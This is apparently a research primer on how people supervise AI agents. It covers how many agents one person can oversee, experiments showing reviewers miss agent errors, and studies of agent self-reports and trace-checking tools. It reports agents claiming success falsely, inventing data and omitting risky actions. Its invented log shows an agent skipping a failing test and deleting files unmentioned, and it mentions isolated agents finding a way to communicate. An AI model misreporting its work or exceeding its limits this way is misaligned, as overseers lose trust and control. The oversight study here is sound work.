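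These answers are compatible, because a developer can have less work in total but find the remaining work harder when the agent writes the code and the developer has to check it. Of the respondents, 83% reported a lighter workload, and 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half reported both, close to the 52% expected if the two answers were unrelated. Developers who reported a lighter workload were therefore about as likely as respondents overall to find supervision demanding.

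Self-reports are weak evidence of how much work agents save. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experienced developers believed AI tools had sped them up, although they took 19% longer. The survey's respondents were volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions, mostly because the others looked careless or automated. The question about tracking changes doesn't separate people using one agent from people using several. The survey is good evidence that developers find supervision tiring, but it doesn't show how many agents one person can supervise.

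### The "brain fry" survey

Coverage of *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) also gives a limit of three. The Harvard Business Review article is based on a survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies, and most of its authors work for Boston Consulting Group. It defines brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of the AI users surveyed said they had experienced it, and that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

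The figure of three comes from a different question, in which workers rated their own productivity from 1 to 5. Isarta's *Brain Fry* reports average ratings of 3.3 for people with one AI tool, 3.8 with two, 4.1 with three, and 3.7 with four or more.

The survey counted tools, so it doesn't show that people can supervise three agents. One tool can run many agents, and a worker's three tools may be a chatbot, a translator and a meeting note-taker. The averages also compare different people, and those with four or more tools may have different jobs from those with three. Nobody measured what the workers produced or how many errors they missed. Most of the 14 developers at Microsoft also settled on three, but they were counting sessions, so their number doesn't confirm the survey's.

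The 14% figure is also hard to interpret. Respondents could answer yes after a single bad afternoon, and they had to judge for themselves whether AI had caused their fatigue. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives rates of 26% in marketing and 18% in software engineering. That is odd if supervising agents is the main cause, since software engineers probably do more of it. The survey does suggest that some people find heavy AI use exhausting. One of the researchers said the feeling goes away when people take a break.

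### Agents that interact

The basic formula treats each agent's work as independent. In the earlier example of three agents that overwrote one another's settings, a reader could not judge B's report without also reading C's record. Each report needs more cross-checking as agents share more files or messages.

Suppose that each reading takes 4 minutes plus 1 minute for every other agent whose work might have affected the result. With n agents, a reading takes 4 + (n − 1) minutes, and the supervisor can keep up as long as

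(n − 1) × (4 + (n − 1)) ≤ 12.

The largest n that satisfies this is 3, so one person can supervise three interacting agents, compared with four independent ones. The gap widens as agents work longer unattended. With 24 minutes of neglect time, one person can supervise seven independent agents but only four interacting ones.

Interaction between agents also shortens neglect time, because an agent that is working correctly can start producing useless results when another agent changes a file it depends on. Its request for help may then arrive at the same time as several others with the same cause, which makes queues longer than the table above suggests.

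Developers who run agents in parallel try to make them independent. Eleven of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed divided up the code or the tasks so that agents would not touch one another's work. One developer who had let agents work on the same code found that reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have. Supervisors can't always keep agents separate. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were supposed to be isolated but found a way to communicate.

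### Errors that give no signal

The robots in the maze stopped when they were stuck, so anyone looking at the screen could see which ones needed help. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by letting robots run alone, and this gave an overestimate. Videotapes showed that people often redirected a robot early because they could see it heading into a dead end. A supervisor of software agents usually cannot see this, because an agent heading for a dead end produces the same kind of text as one making progress, and it may finish by reporting success.

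In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. In these cases, the observed neglect time is longer than the real one because the agent's useful work ended before the agent stopped. If the supervisor accepts the report without checking it, the observed interaction time is also shorter than the real one.

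If half of the 12-minute runs go wrong at the 6-minute mark and show no sign of it, the average useful time falls to 9 minutes. If it takes 10 minutes of reading to find out which runs went wrong, the fan-out is 9/10 + 1 = 1.9. A supervisor who reads for only 4 minutes can still keep four agents busy, but half of the runs they accept may be wrong.

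## What reviewers find and miss in agent traces

More time to read helps supervisors only if they can find the errors by reading. Researchers have recently tested this by asking people to judge an agent's work. Participants missed many of the errors, often while feeling confident, even though the tasks were short, there was usually only one agent, and many of them already used such systems.

### Small errors in long traces

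*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web and runs code. Its trace contains the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, participants had the agent work on three tasks at once: adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart, saving every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file, and calculating what a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Among the attempts that finished, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations were still wrong.

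Many of these errors were small missteps within a sensible plan. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right total. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and one of them happened to be watching at the time. In the failed pizza order, the agent added two items to the cart, but the log recorded three. The participant believed the log, and reading it more closely would not have revealed the error.

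These counts combine the agent's mistakes with people's failures to catch them. In the other two studies, participants judged finished runs, which gives a cleaner measure of what reviewers miss. The second study compared three summaries that the researchers prepared by hand and displayed beside the full trace.

| Summary | Contents | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
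|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short justification of the answer, linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the flowchart may have had the hardest ones. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one added, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart can make this mistake more likely because it shows the sound plan and leaves out the step that went wrong. But participants also felt lost when a summary didn't show the process. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification and four times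 with the flowchart.

For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist and assumptions to the relevant lines and screenshots in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| Result | Ordinary trace | New interface |
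|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers missed | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants missed as many wrong answers with the new interface as with the ordinary trace. The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that participants had rejected with the ordinary trace. The time saving is also uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The interval for the rise in participants' confidence barely excludes zero.

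The row of green check marks probably contributed to the higher confidence. The display made the agent's claims easier to find, but the researchers marked each requirement according to the agent's own account, so a check mark appeared even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met the requirement.

### Checks that could not expose the error

A reviewer can also check a lot without testing the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who used a coding agent to write short Python functions. Participants reviewed the agent's code, not a trace of its steps. Each participant had six tasks. The agent's first version was correct in two, failed the supplied checks in two, and had silent defects in the other two, meaning that the code was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic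 functionality.

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the bug. Testing a $20 charge with a $20 refund would, because the code would return $20 instead of zero. To think of that test, a participant had to suspect a problem with refunds, or at least go through the requirements one by one.

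Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The table shows how far participants got in each task.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
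| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant test or question | 26 |
| Fixed the defect by reading and editing the code | 2 |

In 28 of the 43 failures, the participant had made extra checks, but none that could have exposed the defect. A company that only confirms that reviewers ran tests would count all 28 as careful reviews. One participant asked the agent to generate tests and then ran them, but this let the agent decide what to test, which was the most important part of the review.

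The five cases of unrecognised evidence also matter because a participant who runs a useful test still has to know what the result should have been, much as a reader of the invented orders trace has to compare 309 with 312.

These results depend heavily on which defects the study used. Participants fixed 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in the hardest task. Some said they would have checked more carefully if the work had mattered. The overall rate of 39% is therefore a poor guide to how often professional reviewers miss defects in their own projects.

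### Confidence and accuracy

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first of two rounds, they fixed just 10 of the 36 silent defects, and their confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. They then saw how their solutions had performed, but their average confidence on tasks with silent defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 in the second round.

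Reviewers' stated confidence is therefore a very weak indicator of whether they have found the problem. Dissanayake and colleagues looked for better indicators and found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Part of this gap may be the time participants spent fixing the defects they found.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness indicated whether they had caught a defect better than their confidence ratings did, but only when the researchers compared the same participant's ratings across tasks. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost a point higher (out of 5), on average, on the task where they caught it. They gave these ratings after the task, so finding the defect may have made them feel they had been more thorough.

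Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed a defect and 43% when they didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who tracks keystrokes could easily mistake careful reviewers for idle ones. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

Both experiments measured confidence on simple scales, and participants faced no consequences for wrong answers. But confidence was a poor guide to missed errors in both, even though the experiments used different kinds of work and different agents. The Magentic-UI experiment also suggests that a better interface could make a company's reviewers feel much more confident without reducing the number of errors they miss.

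### Oversight in everyday development

Outside the laboratory, developers do much of their oversight before an agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, twelve of whom worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Their oversight took four forms:

- setting limits and standing instructions, such as a list of things the agent may never delete;
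- planning the work with the agent and dividing it into small tasks;
- watching the agent while it works;
- reviewing the result.

Developers discussed reviewing the agent's results more than any other form of oversight. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never set out to read its reasoning as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks made this less necessary, because the agent soon finished and left something the developer could test. When one developer noticed an agent taking the wrong approach, new instructions didn't correct it, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

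The developers still found the code hard to review because they hadn't written it. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. Asking the agent to fix a problem also gave them more to read, because it might have changed other parts of the code.

Some developers reviewed very carefully, and one read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him knowing exactly how the code worked when they made decisions. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, which is a sensible use of limited time if nobody later puts the prototypes into service.

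### How checking gets weaker

Reviewers who can't read everything have to take shortcuts. These are often reasonable, but each lets through certain kinds of error.

The simplest shortcut is to sample. One developer spot-checked whether the agent had missed important files. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies sometimes opened only some of the screenshots that supported a claim. Sampling works well when reviewers choose at random and the same error occurs in many places. But they usually pick whatever looks important, so they can miss a single bad step elsewhere.

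Other reviewers skim everything. The developers described "eyeballing" function names, explanations and lists of changes. This can catch a file that doesn't belong, but rarely a wrong value in the right place. Skimming also makes reviewers rely more on how the text sounds. Several developers treated a good plan as evidence of good work. One said he looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did "in between", although the agent in the aquarium task guessed the youth price during those steps.

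People also check what is easy to check. In the last Magentic-UI study, nine of the twelve participants checked parts with a clear right answer, such as the arithmetic. It is much harder to tell whether an agent searched all the relevant sources. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." Similarly, developers rely on test results because they are faster to read than code, but tests only cover what somebody thought to test.

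Finally, some reviewers notice a problem and approve the work anyway. One participant saw that the agent had taken its aquarium prices from an unofficial website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it. Approval also becomes the default when it requires no action, as in an experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In it, 22 people used mock websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked to share personal data. Each person did eight tasks alone and, for eight others, watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, and was counted as approving its actions if they let the video run.

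Most participants stepped in when the agent did something unexpected and otherwise accepted its choices without much thought. Yet people avoided more of the manipulations when they worked with the agent than when they worked alone. Their avoidance rate rose for ten of the 16 designs, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two.

Much of the overseers' success was probably due to the agent. In tests without a person, Operator had avoided eleven of the manipulations by itself and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Overseers had avoidance rates of about 91% or higher on the eleven. They did worse on the five that Operator had left to a person, which were also the hardest for people working alone.

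| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful options selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems necessary | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |

There were only about ten to twelve people behind each percentage, so individual differences, including the fall for registration, could easily be chance.

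Participants avoided more manipulations when watching the agent than when working alone, but noticed slightly fewer of them. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, they answered no 66% of the time after watching the agent and 59% after working alone. They often stopped a task because the agent had skipped something, such as the terms and conditions, without noticing the manipulation. They looked mainly at what the agent had selected. One said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why the agent made its choices, which took attention away from the website.

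### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Automation bias, which the AI Act warns about, is excessive reliance on machines. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when a developer accepts faulty code because the checks passed. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine even though other available information shows that the machine is wrong. The participant who believed the log about the pizza order made this kind of error, because the cart on the screen showed something else.

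The clearest signs of this bias are in the interviews, where developers trusted agents most when they knew least about the subject. One relied on the agent for details of a software library he had never used. Another delivered a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and said "they looked legit". He trusted the agent partly because he had no better way to judge the code.

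The experiments provide weaker evidence for automation bias as a cause. To show that people trust a machine too much, researchers have to compare them with people who do the same task without it, or who believe a person did the work. Of the three experimental projects, only Tang and colleagues' included such a comparison, and people mostly did better with the agent. The participants who missed the refund defect might also have missed it in a colleague's code. One developer said that agent-written code sometimes needs stricter review than a person's.

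In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that can arise even for people without bias. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave the operators the tasks they could not automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill and a current understanding of the process, but operators lose both when the machine does the everyday work. People are also bad at watching for rare failures. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator, may require the most investment in training.

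Several results fit her account. In the coding experiment, self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that overseers need to be able to do the work themselves, a skill they stop practising when they delegate it. In preliminary interviews for the same project, one person said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. But none of these studies followed people for months, so they don't show that overseeing agents caused anyone to lose skill.

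There is also a hint that success makes people less careful. When a task with a silent defect came right after one with a visible failure, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, and the order of tasks made no difference overall. The effect is plausible, but a review process designed around it would rest on very little evidence.

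### Can better design and training make oversight work?

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh argue that putting a person in the loop does not make a system safe. They say effective oversight requires a person to know what the agent can and cannot do, observe its relevant actions, control what it may do, and intervene in time. In their view, companies concentrate on intervention and neglect the knowledge and observation it depends on.

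In the computational biology laboratory they studied, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged the measurements for each fly and then across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly moved at nearly the average speed, so the final figures fell within the permitted range and the agent would have passed a check of its output. The team found the problem only by reconstructing how the agent had reached the result. This required expert knowledge, time and access to the records, and an approval button provides none of these.

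The experiments support this argument. Even with a checklist linked to the evidence, people missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. A display that the developer builds from the agent's own account will also repeat the agent's false claims, as the green check marks did. Passi and Singh are similarly sceptical about asking an agent to explain itself, because its explanation can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

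But there is a good case that design and training can do much more than they do now. Oversight varied widely within these experiments, which suggests that its failures are not inevitable. In the coding study, participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. About 91% made extra checks in both rounds, so they improved by choosing better checks and understanding the results, both of which people can learn. If one short round of feedback can produce this gain, proper training with realistic defects might achieve a good deal more. However, practice with the interface may explain some of the improvement, since every participant received feedback and the study had no comparison group.

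A well-designed display can also make a hard judgment easy. For example, a researcher analyzing video of a walking fly can plot the positions of its left and right front legs. These legs alternate, so the plot should show two lines rising and falling in opposite phase. If it doesn't, the researcher can see within seconds that something is wrong. This works because a biologist chose a signal that has to be present if the analysis is sound. The plot is far more useful than a scrolling log, but it won't reveal every error. Labels that are all off by one video frame would still look plausible.

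The two sides are closer than the title *The Oversight Fallacy* suggests. Passi and Singh ask for better displays, clearer controls and more training. They also want organisations to give reviewers time, the authority to stop an agent, and a right to the relevant records after an incident. Their disagreement is with companies that treat the user as the main safeguard. A supporter of better design could reply that a good enough tool makes an ordinary user an adequate safeguard, at least for ordinary tasks.

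The evidence so far suggests that design and training can reduce errors, but not enough to justify relying on one reviewer when an error would be serious. Participants in the coding study left almost half of the defects in place even in their better round. None of the experiments varied a reviewer's authority or right to see records, so the organisational remedies are even less tested than the interfaces. Passi and Singh studied the laboratory closely but did not compare it with one organised differently. Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so its agreement with the primer is not independent confirmation.

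### From one agent to many

Most of these results involve a single agent and a task that took a few minutes to check. Even a small team of agents produces much more to read. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five agents worked out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about 30 minutes to read at 238 words a minute. Participants in the last Magentic-UI study took less than four minutes per answer on average.

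A moderate chance of missing each error can also make it unlikely that a reviewer catches them all. Suppose a reviewer has 20 finished runs, four of which contain a wrong answer, and catches each wrong answer with a probability of 13/24, the rate in that study. If the errors are independent, the chance of catching all four is (13/24)⁴, or about 9%. If they share a cause, the reviewer may understand one and quickly find the others, or may overlook all four for the same reason.

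Reviewers probably also did better in these experiments than they would in practice, because errors were common. Half of the answers in the last Magentic-UI study were wrong, and two of every three coding tasks began with a defect. People tend to miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, and a reviewer of fairly reliable agents may see dozens of good runs before a bad one.

The shortcuts also become less reliable when agents affect one another. A sound plan for one agent doesn't show what another agent did to its files. Passing tests mean little if a second agent has switched off the one that would have failed, as in the invented trace. A person who watches one agent's choices closely may not see the work of the agent causing the trouble, much as the overseers on the mock websites didn't see the other products.

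None of these experiments measured how much worse people do as the number of agents grows. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study supervised three runs at once, but nobody did the same tasks one at a time for comparison. People probably miss more with more agents, but we can't tell from these studies how much more.

Agents could also help a reviewer by checking one another. One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and had more confidence in the answer if they agreed. This is sensible if the agents work separately and tend to make different mistakes. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they run on the same model, read the same false document or exchange messages before answering. In the Hugging Face case, hundreds of agents shared a message board and often the same model, so a reviewer could have learned very little from their agreement.

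## Summaries by agents and by other models

A reviewer who can't read every record usually starts from a summary, so it matters who wrote it and how much it covers. In a self-report, the agent that did the work also decides what to mention. A separate model may notice mistakes the agent overlooked, but it has to infer from the transcript what the agent was trying to do. A coordinating agent that reports on its whole team is still describing its own work, and it often relies on the other agents' self-reports.

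A summary of one run can leave out the step that went wrong, and a summary of a thousand runs can leave out the one run in which an agent deleted something important, even if it describes all the common failures correctly.

### What agents report about their own work

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared what coding agents reported with what they had done. They used a public collection of 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, that developers had recorded while working on their own software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran 83% of the sessions. A model split each agent's final message into single claims. The researchers then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, by a shared file name or command where possible and otherwise by a model's judgment. They defined omission as the share of actions that no claim refers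 to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to / all actions in the log)

In the 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a log, agents left an average of 90.6% of their actions out of their reports.

A second measure, recoverability, tests how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the final message alone. A model read only that message and listed the actions it implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and executing. The researchers compared the number of actions of each type with the log. Precision is the share of the listed actions that have a match in the log, and recall is the share of the log that the list covers. The score combines them:

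F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average was 0.202, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as about a fifth of the log. That is slightly generous, because a list with no wrong entries scores 0.2 when it covers only 11% of the log.

The following invented log has ten actions. The user had asked an agent to correct the date format in an export program.

```
 1  read     export.py
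 2  read     settings file
 3  search   code for date formats
 4  read     test file
 5  edit     export.py
 6  run      tests: 11 passed, 1 failed
 7  edit     test file: skip the failing test
 8  run      tests: 11 passed, 1 skipped
 9  delete   folder of old exports
10  commit   changes
```

The agent could have ended with any of these three reports:

| Self-report | Actions mentioned | Omission |
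|---|---|---|
| "I fixed the date format in export.py and committed the change. All tests pass." | 5, 8, 10 | 0.7 |
| "I read export.py, the settings and the tests, searched for date formats, edited export.py, ran the tests and committed." | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 10 | 0.3 |
| "I fixed the date format, but I skipped a failing test and deleted the old exports." | 5, 7, 9 | 0.7 |

The second report has by far the best score, although it does not mention the two actions the user most needs to know about. The third report mentions both but scores no better than the first. The first and third reports also have the same recoverability, 0.46, because a reader can correctly infer three of the ten actions from each.

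### Which omissions matter

The average omission of 0.906 mostly reflects how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim, even "I updated the five settings files", can match only one action, so four claims about 59 actions cannot bring omission below 0.93. A good summary should leave out most actions, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich concede that a report on every action would be as long as the log.

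A high score is also a weak warning sign. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. But developers rewrite code for many harmless reasons, so this comparison can't show that the omissions were harmless.

To separate harmful omissions from harmless ones, a measure would have to weight each action by how likely it is to change the reader's decision, and by how much a wrong decision would cost:

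harmful omission = total weight of the unmentioned actions / total weight of all actions

If steps 7 and 9 in the example each have a weight of 1 and the other steps have a weight of 0, the first two reports score 1 and the third scores 0. Choosing the weights is difficult because the same deletion can be routine in one run and disastrous in another.

A simple approximation would be a fixed list of things that an agent must mention, such as irreversible commands, changes to tests, and failures it did not fix. Such a list wouldn't make reports much longer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as recursive deletions, or about one for every five sessions. A more direct test would be to give one group of reviewers only the self-report and another the full log and plenty of time, then count how often their decisions differ.

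Neither omission measure covers false claims. About a third of the claims in the study were about outcomes, such as a bug being fixed, and these are the most important to check and the hardest to confirm from a log. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the text of the test files. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained no push. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think the agents may well have believed what they reported, but the reports would still mislead a reader who relied on them.

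### Drift toward the plan

In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, the agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether the final report then follows the plan or the work. They compared sequences of action types by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed:

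divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

repair = LCS(report, plan) / length of report − LCS(report, log) / length of report

Suppose an agent plans to edit a file and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one and never runs a test, but reports an edit and a successful test. Only one of the two planned steps, the edit, is in the log, so divergence is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Both reported steps are in the plan, but only one is in the log, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive repair value means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

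The reports did not generally favour the plan. The median repair was zero, and repair was positive in 39% of sessions. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55), and the relationship held after the researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences.

Part of this relationship follows from the formulas. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in the same order. The report then shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, so repair cannot be positive. This limit loosens as divergence grows. The researchers could estimate how much drift remains after accounting for this effect by comparing their results with those from pairing each plan and log with a report from another session. Until then, the drift is plausible but less certain than the correlation suggests. The drift also concerns only the order of action types, so a report can drift toward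 the plan without containing a false statement.

### Layered summaries of many runs

Developers usually summarise a large collection of transcripts in layers, much as the investigators did in the Hugging Face case. Software splits the records into pieces, models extract facts from the pieces and summarise them, and other models group the results into a report that cites the original records.

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a tool called Agent Debugger to find out why a coding agent failed some of its tasks. In *Insights Generator*, Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026) built a system of the same name at Scale AI that looks for patterns across a whole collection of runs. An orchestrator agent directs scout agents, which read a sample of runs and suggest hypotheses, and investigator agents, which each test one hypothesis on every run. The orchestrator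 can send out more of either kind until it judges the findings sufficient.

| Step | Agent Debugger | Insights Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Each message goes into its own file, and all runs of one task go into one folder | Each run goes into a searchable store under a short identifier |
| Extract | An agent searches the files for the cause of a failure or success | A model answers the same question about every run |
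| Summarise | The agent writes a report on each task, including whether the runs passed | An investigator marks its hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive |
| Group | A single overview combines the reports on all tasks | The investigator compares groups, such as failed and successful runs |
| Report with pointers | The reader gets the overview, the task reports and the original messages | The reader gets the confirmed findings, how common each one is, and the identifiers of example runs |

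Insights Generator analyzed runs in which agents used Python to answer difficult academic questions. In 94 of the 112 such runs that gave a wrong answer, the code ran without an error but implemented the wrong mathematical model. A reviewer who opened ten of those 112 runs might well suspect this pattern but couldn't tell how common it was.

Manglik and colleagues tested whether the reports help people. They gave professional software engineers 90 minutes to improve an agent's scaffold (the prompts, tools and code around its model) for spreadsheet tasks. Six engineers had a report from Insights Generator, and six had one from a simpler system that also used several agents.

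| Scaffold | Spreadsheet tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Before any changes | 27.0% |
| After changes with the simpler system's report | 43.2% |
| After changes with the Insights Generator report | 57.4% |

The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but all six engineers in a group read the same report, so the study compares two reports and is weaker evidence about the systems that produced them. No engineer worked without a report, so the engineers might have achieved part of the gain without one. When a coding agent did the same job, it raised the pass rate from a little over 40% to 78% with no report and to 84% with reports from Insights Generator. On a harder set of professional tasks, the engineers' scaffolds scored 20.5% and 18.4%, close to the original's 19.4%.

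In a separate study, twelve experts rated each finding in two such reports without knowing which system had produced it. The reports averaged 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, and the experts agreed poorly with one another. People may therefore be unable to tell from reading a summary how useful it will be. Measuring what readers can do with a summary is a better test, though it takes much more work.

Agent Debugger's reports went to another agent, which used them to edit the scaffold and predicted the effect of each edit. It predicted 51% of the tasks its edits fixed but only 11% of the tasks they broke. A report on why runs fail may not include enough information about what already works.

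Layered summaries are also fairly expensive. An average Insights Generator report on the shorter runs cost $44 and took 48 minutes, and one on the harder professional tasks cost about $174. Paying an engineer to read hundreds of runs would still cost much more.

### How well models find errors in traces

All of these layers depend on a model that can recognise errors. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 148 traces, some from a team of agents answering research questions and some from a single agent repairing software. Annotators with debugging experience marked 841 errors. Models then had to identify each error's type and the trace entry where it occurred. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% overall, and models did worse on longer traces.

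*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest scores. It compares a model that reads the whole trace at once with a framework in which the same model judges each entry separately and also assesses the run as a whole. The table shows the share of reported errors with both the right type and the right location.

| Method | Research questions | Software repair |
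|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, in the framework | 61.6% | 63.8% |

GPT-5.4 did no better than the older model when it read whole traces, so splitting the trace seems to matter more than a year of progress in models. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, the company that developed the framework, so an independent test would be more convincing. The measure also counts only the errors the model reported, so a model that reports ten errors and gets six right scores 60%, whether it missed two others or twenty.

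The whole-trace scores are surprisingly low. About 29% of all entries in the dataset contain an error, so marking entries at random would be right about 29% of the time. Ignoring error type, GPT-5.4 gave the correct location for 29% of the errors it reported in the research traces and 7% in the software traces. It may have noticed some real errors but miscopied the entries' 16-character codes. Manglik and colleagues saw fewer invented references when they gave their runs short identifiers.

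The annotators probably missed some errors too, and a model that found one of these would lose points for it. They spent 30 to 40 minutes on each trace, but the research traces averaged 287,000 tokens, and a trace of that length would take about 15 hours to read in full at 238 words a minute. A person can skip much of the text because it is formatting and repetition.

One run from the research traces shows that judging each entry separately is not enough. An agent failed to find two airflow figures it had to get from a YouTube video and made them up. Madvil and colleagues compared what their framework found in this run from the two perspectives.

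| Error | Found by judging the whole run | Found by judging each entry |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's searches returned nothing relevant | Yes | No |
| The agent repeated calls that had already failed | Yes | No |
| The agent called a tool with the wrong arguments | No | Yes |
| The agent invented the figures | Yes | Yes |

Another test is to find the decisive step in a failed run. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, define this as the first failure from which the agents never recover. They took 62.5 hours to annotate 170 failed runs by hand, or about 22 minutes per run. Their tool, also called AgentRx, writes rules that a correct run should obey and checks every step against them. In one run, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirts were available, and AgentRx wrote a rule that recounted them from the shop's data. The tool then lists all violations with the evidence, and GPT-5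 reads this list along with the run and names the decisive step.

| Failed runs | Median steps | Exact step found, GPT-5 alone | Exact step found, with the list of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service for a shop | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud computing incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Web and file tasks by a team of agents | 33 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Mixed runs from two earlier datasets | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

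The list helped most in customer service, where written policies define what an agent may do. It made almost no difference for the team of agents, the case closest to the multi-agent records that reviewers struggle with. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that AgentRx also did poorly on some unfamiliar material, scoring 8% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. The paper's own method had the best average across all its tests, but that average was only 34%.

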